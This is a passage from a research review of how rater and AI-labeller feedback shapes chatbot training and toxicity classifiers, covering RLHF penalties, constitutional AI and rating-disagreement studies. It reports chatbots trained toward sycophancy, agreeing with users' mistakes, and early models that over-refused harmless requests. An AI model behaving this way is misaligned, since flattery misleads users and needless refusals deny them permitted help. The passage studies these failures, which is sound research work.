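The same arithmetic makes the method useful against abuse. If raters prefer a civil reply to an insulting one by 90 to 10, a drift-penalty weight of 0.1 turns even starting odds into about 3.5 billion to one in favour of the civil reply. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the drift penalty with a bonus for varied replies, so that the optimal chatbot gives each kind of reply as often as raters chose it. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. It would keep the dialect replies at 40%, but it would also keep the insults at 10%, which is too many. Neither formula separates raters' prejudices from their sound judgements, so someone has to decide which disagreements among raters the chatbot should preserve.

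Real training usually stops well short of the theoretical optimum. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. At that weight, the optimum would turn a 60–40 preference into odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, a number with 177 digits. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary, because it reduced the reward so little during most of the training. When the penalty has so little effect, how far the model changes depends mainly on when engineers stop training. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has also relied on early stopping.

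The formula also assumes unlimited comparisons and a chatbot that can adjust the probability of each reply separately. In practice, a change that makes one reply more likely also changes the probability of many others. A reward model may fail to detect a slight preference when votes are noisy. In 100 comparisons, a reply that raters prefer 60% of the time can easily win anywhere from 50 to 70.

Even so, a skewed reward can push a chatbot in the predicted direction long before training reaches the optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a different skew, a preference for replies that agree with the user's mistakes. They proved that under weak training pressure, agreement increases if agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. To see how often that happens, they added a user's wrong guess to factual questions,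 as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward.

They then tested what happens when a chatbot writes several replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Considering more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others. This experiment selected replies without retraining the chatbot, but a version trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistakes more often than the version before it.

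Choosing the reply with the highest reward can also magnify the dialect skew. If a system draws six replies that differ only in dialect, and each is equally likely to be in standard English or another dialect, at least one will be in standard English 98.4% of the time. The system will then choose a standard English reply, however small the reward gap is.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

A rater who picks the better reply may be weighing several things. For example, a teacher might ask which slurs to put on a school's blocklist. Reply A lists and explains them, while reply B refuses. If A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, B scores 0 for both, and the overall score is helpfulness minus w times harm, then A wins by 1 when w is 1, and B wins by 1 when w is 3. With one combined rating, each rater chooses a value of w without stating it, and the reward model learns a blend of these choices.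 If the finished chatbot refuses too much, its makers can't tell whether raters thought the answers were dangerous or just poor.

OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they judged replies to train InstructGPT, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI had also asked the contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected class. Ouyang and colleagues used the answers to evaluate the model, but the reward model still learned from a single ranking.

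Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to get it to use abusive language or help with a crime, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The conversation continued from that reply, so workers could explore how badly the model could behave. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the researchers trained a reward model on both.

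The researchers' early chatbots were too cautious. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to how they had collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well for harmlessness. Since workers always continued from the worse reply, the model had few chances to learn a better answer to a harmful request, such as explaining why the request is harmful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

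Tanwar and Atanasova measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training 54 reward models on Anthropic's data for one aim, the other or both. They then tested whether each model gave the highest reward to the best of two or more replies. The harmlessness-only models were right 99% of the time in one test of requests that a chatbot should refuse, but only 6% of the time on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training a chatbot on such rewards would strongly push it to refuse harmless requests. The models trained on both kinds of data didn't combine the strengths of the single-aim models. On average, they got right only 62% of the safety items, and 57% of the helpfulness items, that at least one single-aim model had got right. These were small models, however, and Bai and colleagues found that larger ones handle the two aims together better.

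With separate scores, developers can also set a limit on harm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The chatbot learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a set limit. The researchers then test it on prompts kept out of training and reject it unless the results show with enough confidence that the average is within the limit. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model. If raters mistook a dialect for hostility, a chatbot could pass the test by avoiding that dialect. Because the limit applies to an average, a chatbot could also pass despite a few vicious replies if most of its replies were mild.

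### Feedback from written principles

Collecting harmlessness comparisons is expensive and means paying people to provoke and read abuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI labeller for harmlessness. People wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". The model drafted a reply to a provocative prompt, criticised the draft using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten replies. An AI labeller then compared pairs of new replies according to the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model, as human raters' choices are.

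The wording of an AI labeller's prompt matters as much as the instructions given to human raters. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints one such prompt. The labeller must consider whether a reply is "offensive or discriminatory", whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice carelessly, then answer yes or no. The prompt doesn't say who has to be offended, so the AI labeller applies its own leanings to every reply it judges.

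OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a policy into short statements that an AI labeller can check, such as whether a refusal lectures the user. The results feed into a safety score, and the developers choose how much it counts when they add it to a separate reward for helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues list this among methods that combine two rewards by rule of thumb.

Shapira and colleagues think their results favour feedback based on explicit rules, because it avoids inheriting raters' biases. It does avoid biases that enter through raters' comparisons, but an AI labeller can still pick up biases from the human-written text it learned from. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI feedback has worked even when the labeller and the chatbot were developed from the same starting model. A prejudice in that model could then affect both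 the chatbot's replies and the labeller's verdicts on them, and no human rater would be there to object.

### What people still do in 2026

Anthropic uses human raters as well as written principles. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with its constitution, and lists three jobs for crowd workers: choosing between replies, evaluating safety and attacking the model to expose its faults. The card doesn't give the number of workers or comparisons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the chatbot's behaviour comes from crowd workers' choices and how much from the constitution.

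According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include user data from feedback or bug reports. Such feedback can reward replies that please users rather than ones that are good for them.

People's judgements can also shape the filter around a finished chatbot, as they did with OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier. Such a filter can block an abusive reply that training failed to prevent, but it can also block someone who pastes in a hateful message they have received and asks how to answer it, unless its makers had raters label such cases as harmless. The live classifiers that Anthropic describes for Opus 5's chemical and biological safeguards target dangerous help with weapons rather than toxic language. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes some flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them, so a user whose harmless request triggers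 the classifier may still get an answer.

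## Rating studies of how much people disagree about toxicity

Researchers measure how much toxicity ratings depend on who the raters are by giving many people the same texts and instructions and comparing their answers.

### How often raters disagree

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same point on the scale for only 15% of the comments. They agreed even less about why a comment was toxic. All five ticked the same categories, such as "insult" or "threat", for just 0.4% of the comments they all considered toxic.

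These figures overstate the disagreement on an ordinary feed, because the researchers picked many comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot. A comment also counts as disagreement if one person rated it "slightly toxic" and the other four rated it "not at all toxic". To find the serious splits, Kumar and colleagues scored the ratings from 0 to 4 and calculated the variance for each comment, which was 3 or more for 7.5% of comments. But the variance is 3.2 when one person chooses 4 and the other four choose 0, so these comments include some with a single dissenter.

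Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose a measure that picks out opposing camps:

opposition index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

On Kumar and colleagues' scale, 0 and 1 are low and 3 and 4 are high. A four–one split between low and high ratings gives an index of 0.4, a three–two split gives 0.8, and an even split gives 1. One of Zhang and Çöltekin's examples, from another dataset, is a post that tells men not to call their girlfriends two insulting names. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, perhaps because it repeats the insults.

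Rates of unanimity are hard to compare between studies, since a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined four moderation datasets in *The Ghost Annotator*. Raters were unanimous on 36% of the texts in a dataset with about six raters per text, and on 0.5% in one with about 32. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, avoids this problem. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.27 for Kumar and colleagues' ratings and 0.24 for DICES, the chatbot conversations collected by Aroyo and colleagues. Both values are much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

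Someone who rates a comment as toxic may still want it left up. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 30% of participants would never remove a comment, and a tenth of them had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A filter trained on toxicity ratings therefore removes some comments that its raters would have kept.

### Beliefs, experience and identity

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each rater trait was related to the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other measured traits constant. The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages, assuming for illustration that the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

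| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Comments flagged if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion "very important" | "Not important" | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

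Men and women did not differ reliably. Religious people and LGBTQ+ people both flagged more comments than average, though they may often have flagged different ones. An average over random comments can hide a strong reaction to one kind of comment, such as an attack on the rater's own group.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people rate the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African-American English and five with swearwords. The participants also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including one that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The higher people scored on that questionnaire, the less racist they tended to find the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. More conservative participants also tended to rate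 these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44.

The rater's own race mattered less. Black raters rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and White raters rated it 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ reliably on whether those posts were racist, or on how offensive the posts in African-American English were. But only 13% of the participants were Black, and five hand-picked posts are a small sample from which to generalize about any kind of text.

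In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts. Each post got ratings from two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters. People with higher scores for racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings, and conservatives rated posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A project that balanced its raters by race but not by politics could therefore still get skewed labels.

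For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race. Everyone rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers then dropped 19 people for careless work. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) give an example from this data in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so a majority vote among the White raters alone would not have labelled it unsafe.

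Across all the conversations, demographic traits predicted the DICES ratings only weakly, according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. This is compatible with the lynching example, because a trait can strongly affect how people rate some conversations while hardly affecting the ratings of others. Homan and colleagues combined the 350 conversations with 990 others, rated by people in India and the United States, and found that race and gender had strong effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Some of their estimates rest on very few people; for example, only 10 of the 252 raters identified as Indigenous.

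None of these studies can show that identity causes the difference in ratings. Researchers can't assign people a race or a religion at random, and these traits correlate with politics, region, education and experience of harassment. Kumar and colleagues adjusted for several of these, but not for everything that might matter. They also asked about past experience after the rating task, so reading nasty comments may have influenced the answers. A company can still take the associations as a warning that a different pool of raters would produce different labels.

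### Raters from the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* collected toxicity ratings from 828 people in the United States for 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post received six ratings, half from members of the group it was about and half from outsiders. Group members and outsiders disagreed about the toxicity of 27.5% of the posts.

Some of that gap is due to chance. If 30% of all people would call a text toxic, two panels of three drawn from the same population would reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time. But chance alone would make outsiders miss harm that the in-group saw about as often as they saw harm where the in-group saw none, and the study found that the balance depended on which group the posts were about. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people, and more often saw harm where the in-group saw none in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people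 and LGBTQ+ people. The two kinds of error were more balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

Making all raters stricter or more lenient would therefore reduce one kind of labeling error but increase the other.

This result seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that LGBTQ+ raters flag more comments than other people do, but the tasks were different. Kumar and colleagues' raters judged real comments on any subject, whereas the *ModelCitizens* raters judged whether machine-written posts about a particular group would be toxic to that group. Outsiders had to guess how other people would feel, and may have overestimated the toxicity out of caution.

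Members of a group also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. They collected 100 texts for each of three slurs, used against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Six to nine members of the targeted group judged each set. One question was whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group. Agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. When the raters imagined an author from outside the group, alpha was about 0.25 for two of the slurs and −0.06 for the n-word, which is slightly worse than chance.

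The raters had no training and did not see the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. In one tweet, people wanted "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. Some texts used the words in unrelated senses, such as British slang for cigarettes. More context might remove some of the disagreement, but interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history also contributed to it.

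The study had only 21 raters, recruited through networks for AI researchers, so it can't show what share of any community would object to a given use. It does show that one in-group rater can't represent the whole group. Raters also changed many of their verdicts depending on who they imagined had written the text. For texts with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score for identity attacks and the share of raters who wanted the text reported was 0.14 when raters imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

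### How a majority vote can hide an objection

Suppose one fifth of all raters belong to the group that a text is about, and each of them objects to it with probability 0.9. Everyone else objects with probability 0.2. A rater picked at random then objects with probability

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

If five random raters vote and the majority decides, they flag the text when at least three object:

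10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.22

The text therefore gets the label "not toxic" 78% of the time, although nine in ten of the people it is about object to it. The result depends heavily on who is on the panel.

| Target-group members among the five raters | Chance that a random panel has this many | Chance that such a panel flags the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6% |
| 1 | 41% | 17% |
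| 2 | 20% | 41% |
| 3 | 5% | 82% |
| 4 or 5 | under 1% | 96% or more |

Adding more random raters makes the objection less likely to prevail. With 15 raters, the chance that a majority flags the text falls to about 10%, because a larger panel more reliably reflects the whole population, 66% of which doesn't object. The share of raters who flag the text preserves more information, since it tends towards 0.34 as the panel grows. But 0.34 could equally mean that a third of every group mildly dislikes the text, and only a record of who voted which way can distinguish the two cases.

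### Error, information or a reason to weight some raters more

Data projects have traditionally treated disagreement as error, assuming that there is a right answer and that enough votes will average out the mistakes raters make through haste or confusion. Some disagreement is error. Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model of each DICES rater's decisions and compared it with a model of the expert labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. These raters had misunderstood the question, so clearer instructions would help more than treating their ratings as a difference in values.

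Hidden test questions sometimes exclude raters who sincerely disagree, and treating disagreement as error can do the same. Homan and colleagues reduced this risk by checking raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone who disagreed with others unusually often.

Other researchers regard disagreement as information worth keeping. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". In the test set, raters disagreed on 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. For the other 57.4%, at least one rater considered the post normal, which is a bigger dispute for a platform deciding whether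 to act at all.

The crowd workers had also highlighted the words behind their labels. On posts at the hate/offensive boundary, the highlights of two raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of two who chose the same label (0.59 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical highlights). If disagreement came mostly from careless reading, raters who disagreed should have highlighted different words. The overlap therefore suggests that many raters read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech. As Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, three raters per post are too few to rule out error in any particular case.

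A platform that keeps raters' disagreement still has to decide what to do with the post. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* that some views should sometimes count for more, because the targeted group may understand the text better and has more at stake. Evidence can sometimes support the first reason, for example when in-group raters recognise a coded insult that outsiders don't know, but rating studies can't settle the second, which is a moral claim about who should bear the harm from mistakes.

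Weighting is also open to objections, since a group with the decisive vote could use it against fair criticism of its leaders or customs. Chance and colleagues' results show another difficulty, which is deciding who speaks for a divided group. In-group raters are also the targets of the abuse they read, so Muhumuza and colleagues want pay, consent and mental health support to be conditions of recruiting more of them.

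Rating studies can't show which of these positions is correct, because they contain no independent record of which rater was right. More ratings of the lynching reply would measure the gap between Black and White raters more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the reply was safe. An outside standard, such as evidence of harm to readers, could help with some texts, but these studies don't include one.

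### Testing the remedies

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of the same classifier on HateXplain. The first learned the majority labels, and the second learned the vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, so it could learn each rater's habits, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a verdict.

| Trained on | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Accuracy at the hate/offensive boundary | Average confidence when wrong at the boundary |
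|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Each rater separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

All three did badly on disputed posts. Using vote shares did not reliably change accuracy, and modelling each rater reduced it. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be addressed earlier, by using different rating scales and different raters.

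The test was hard to pass, however, because the reference label on a disputed post is usually a two–one vote that could easily have gone the other way. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three raters split, the majority says "hateful" 60% of the time. A classifier that predicted the true split exactly would therefore match the label on only 60% of such posts, about what the first two versions achieved at the boundary. Low accuracy here may be due more to the labels than to the classifiers. The drop in confidence is an improvement, because a platform can send posts to a reviewer when the classifier is unsure.

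Keeping individual ratings may help more when the aim is to train a chatbot. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority vote, and nearly six times as much as using only texts on which everyone agreed. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, with a reduction of 0.229 compared with 0.242 for keeping every rating. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving how strongly raters objected, which doesn't require modelling any individual. But lower average toxicity doesn't show that the chatbot treats the outvoted raters' concerns any better.

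A platform could also let users choose their own thresholds. Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective score above which each participant would want comments hidden. The best single threshold for everyone gave an accuracy of 37%, while personal thresholds averaged 68%. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped little, with age groups doing best at 44%, because people within a group differ too much for one setting to suit them all. The gain from personal thresholds is probably overstated, though, because the researchers seem to have tested each threshold on the same 20 or so ratings they used to choose it. Personal filters also protect only the people who use them, since others may still see an insult that its target has hidden.

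Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules learned from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, which would catch replies that only a minority considers unsafe. But the rules in their models can only mark something as unsafe, so adding more can make the system stricter and never more lenient. The extra rules might help with posts about Asian people, where outsiders tended to miss harm, but they would not stop a filter from removing harmless posts about women.

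Choosing a "jury" can correct both missed toxicity and wrongful flags. In jury learning, a method proposed in 2022, a model predicts how individual raters would judge a text, and the platform decides how many jury seats each group gets. In the earlier example, reserving three of five seats for the targeted group raises the chance of flagging the text from 22% to 82%. If members of the group object to a reclaimed slur with probability 0.1 and outsiders with probability 0.6, five random raters would flag it half the time, but a jury with the same split of seats would flag it only 11% of the time.

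Gupta and colleagues' version predicts the verdicts of groups rather than individuals, so it doesn't need detailed personal data about each rater. The model has one component for each rater group and one for each target group, and it combines the two that apply. With eight groups of each kind, this takes 16 components, whereas a separate output for every pairing would take 64 outputs, many with very few examples to learn from. The platform sets how much each group's predicted verdict counts.

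This kind of jury works only if the system identifies the target correctly and has learned from enough raters in each group. Even then, the jury predicts a typical member's verdict, which represents the group poorly when members disagree as much as Chance and colleagues' raters did. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test a jury on the boundary posts because HateXplain has no information about its raters' backgrounds.

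## Experiments on what shifts a rater's judgement

Researchers can assign raters different instructions, screen layouts or preceding comments, whereas they can't assign them a race or a political outlook. If two randomly chosen groups judge the same texts and only one feature of the task differs, that feature explains any gap in their ratings beyond what chance would produce.

Adding raters removes some distortions and leaves others untouched. Suppose 30% of people would call a comment toxic under ideal conditions, but a badly designed task raises that to 37%. If n raters judge the comment, the share who flag it misses the ideal figure by an expected squared error of

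0.07² + (0.37 × 0.63) / n

The first term is shared skew, which pushes all raters in the same direction and doesn't shrink as n grows. The second is random error, which depends on who happened to rate the comment and does shrink. Random error makes up 90% of the total with five raters, but with 500, skew makes up 91% and the platform's estimate is precise yet still skewed.

### Dialect

The best-known work on dialect, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), combines an analysis of existing labels with an experiment. The analysis covered two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, about 125,000 in all, and used a model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first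 collection wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

The correlations alone don't show that raters were reacting to dialect. The researchers who built the first collection started from a list of hate speech terms, so the tweets they found in each dialect may have differed in other ways. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

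Their experiment tests the raters more directly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 1,351 tweets. The task had three versions, each done by different workers, and every tweet got five ratings in each version. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was asked to consider the author's likely race.

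| Share answering "yes" for tweets in African-American English | Control | Dialect prompt | Race prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both prompts reduced the share of tweets that raters thought could offend someone. Only the race prompt reliably changed how offensive the raters themselves found the tweets. The raters may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced once race came up, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. Without an independent verdict on each tweet, nobody can tell how many of the extra "no" answers were right. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as white, so a more mixed pool might respond differently.

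In a later experiment, *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed eight invented social media posts each to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States, and varied the sender's apparent identity. On average, this made no measurable difference to how hateful people found the posts. The result does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because these posts were mostly open attacks on women, Muslim immigrants or political camps, and "Women should be killed" means the same whoever writes it. Information about the author probably matters most for words that are friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, such as the reclaimed slurs that Chance and colleagues studied.

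### The preceding comment

Jigsaw's raters judged each comment without seeing the one before it. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often such context changes a rating. They gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers and collected three ratings per comment from each group. One group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion.

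The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, nine labels changed from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless. The low percentage understates the effect on toxic comments, because most comments are harmless with or without context. Of the 20 comments that at least one group labelled toxic, both groups labelled only seven toxic.

Some of the labels probably changed by chance, since any two panels of three raters can disagree, and the experiment had no second group without context to show how many. The direction of the shift is also uncertain. If context were equally likely to push a label either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about a quarter of the time. A larger comparison supports a shift toward toxic labels. Raters called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw the context, and 0.6% of 10,000 other comments toxic when they didn't.

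Raters also tended to ignore long context, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues limited it to one comment and asked raters whether that comment was more or less toxic than the one they were rating. This made raters read the context, but it may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 Civil Comments. Five new raters saw each comment below the one it answered, and the researchers compared their votes with the original votes in the archive. The majority label changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same share as before. The share of raters voting "toxic" fell for 24% of comments and rose for about 10%. Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with the Wikipedia study, but most changes in that study went the other way.

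This was not a randomised experiment, because the original votes came from different people several years earlier. The panels also differed in size, and five people can't reproduce a one-in-ten vote exactly, so some scores would have changed even if context made no difference. Individual cases are still informative. In one, a commenter wrote that a group of people had destroyed the environment in their own country and were coming to do the same again, and a reply accused the commenter of "innate bigotry and racism". Seventy per cent of the raters who saw the reply alone called it toxic, but none of those who also saw the original comment did. A filter trained on the votes made without context would learn to remove an objection to prejudice.

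The effect of context also seems to depend on whom a post is about. For *ModelCitizens*, a language model wrote comments to appear before and after each post, in a hostile version and a friendly one. With this context, labels tended to shift towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards harmless for posts about the other five groups. But raters always judged the posts without context first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change.

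Showing raters more of the conversation helps them understand a comment but doesn't make them agree on it. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages judged nearly 3,000 Reddit comments with part of the thread in view. The researchers aimed for about five comments per thread because reading dozens for every judgement would be impractical. They found that many of the remaining disagreements came from defensible readings of the same comment rather than carelessness.

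Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments raters would judge differently in context, and had it pick 250 from the archive. These included clearly more context-sensitive comments than a random 250 did. A platform could therefore save moderators reading time by showing them the preceding comment mainly where it is likely to change their judgement. The Perspective filter also made smaller errors on context-sensitive comments when the researchers put the previous comment in front of the text, but its errors on them remained large.

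### Instructions

Detailed instructions can make raters agree far more often. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and reached 0.15. The formal question therefore did not raise agreement without the detailed guidelines, and people who had only the short definition seem to have fallen back on their own views.

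Labels can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If the guidelines wrongly treat a reclaimed slur as hateful, 20 careful raters will all make the same mistake. Detailed guidelines reduce random error, but they can introduce a shared bias that kappa doesn't measure. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalised people don't help write them.

Raters are also stricter when they identify offensive features than when they decide whether someone broke a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and forum comments. Some participants saw a rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only said whether each of three features was present, such as obscene language in a comment. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation.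 Each group judged 2,000 items per setting, with 20 judgements per item.

The second method produced more violations in all four settings. For forum comments the average gap was under eight percentage points. Participants who judged the rule also had to say which features were present, and they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the others did. This suggests the gap is not just a result of three questions giving people more chances to say "yes" than one. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation.

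The evidence for comments is weaker than for meals or pets. The two versions differed significantly on only 3.5% of individual comments, no more than chance could produce at the usual 5% cutoff, so the evidence comes from the average gap between them. That gap still affected the models. A small classifier was 5.5% more accurate at predicting rule violations when it was trained on direct judgements of the rule, while switching to a larger classifier without changing the labels gained only 2.1%. A site that removes comments based on votes about rudeness may therefore remove more comments than its own raters would if asked what to remove.

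The reason given for a task matters much less. Before showing people the posts, Munzert and colleagues randomly assigned them to read a story introducing the task, about either government regulation of hate speech or campaigners for free speech, or to read neither. Both stories lowered hatefulness ratings by two or three points out of 100, although the researchers had predicted that the regulation story would raise them. By comparison, extreme calls for violence scored 42 points higher than moderately discriminatory posts.

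### Screen layout

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, kept the definitions the same and changed only how the questions appeared on screen. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts. Each person judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for other offensive language. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three ratings in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
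|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters applied the hate speech label a quarter more often in the fourth layout than in the first. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use the first layout because it takes the fewest clicks. That layout may produce fewer labels because people tick one box and move on, even when both apply. Seeing the two options side by side may also make people overthink the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not adding a version with the boxes in reverse order.

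The layouts also affected classifiers trained on the labels. Those trained on labels from the single-screen layout were the worst at predicting offensive language in a test set that combined all five layouts. They scored 0.77 on a measure that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, while the others scored between 0.79 and 0.80. But for hate speech, the predictions of classifiers trained on different layouts agreed more than the raters' majority labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84 compared with 0.48 to 0.60. With only three votes per tweet, the majority label depends a lot on chance, and training on thousands of votes averages much of that out. Training doesn't remove the gap in overall rates, because each classifier learns from the rate in its own labels.

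Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts in the same project, so that no single design determines all the labels. They don't claim that any of the five layouts is the right one.

### Order, fatigue and repeated exposure

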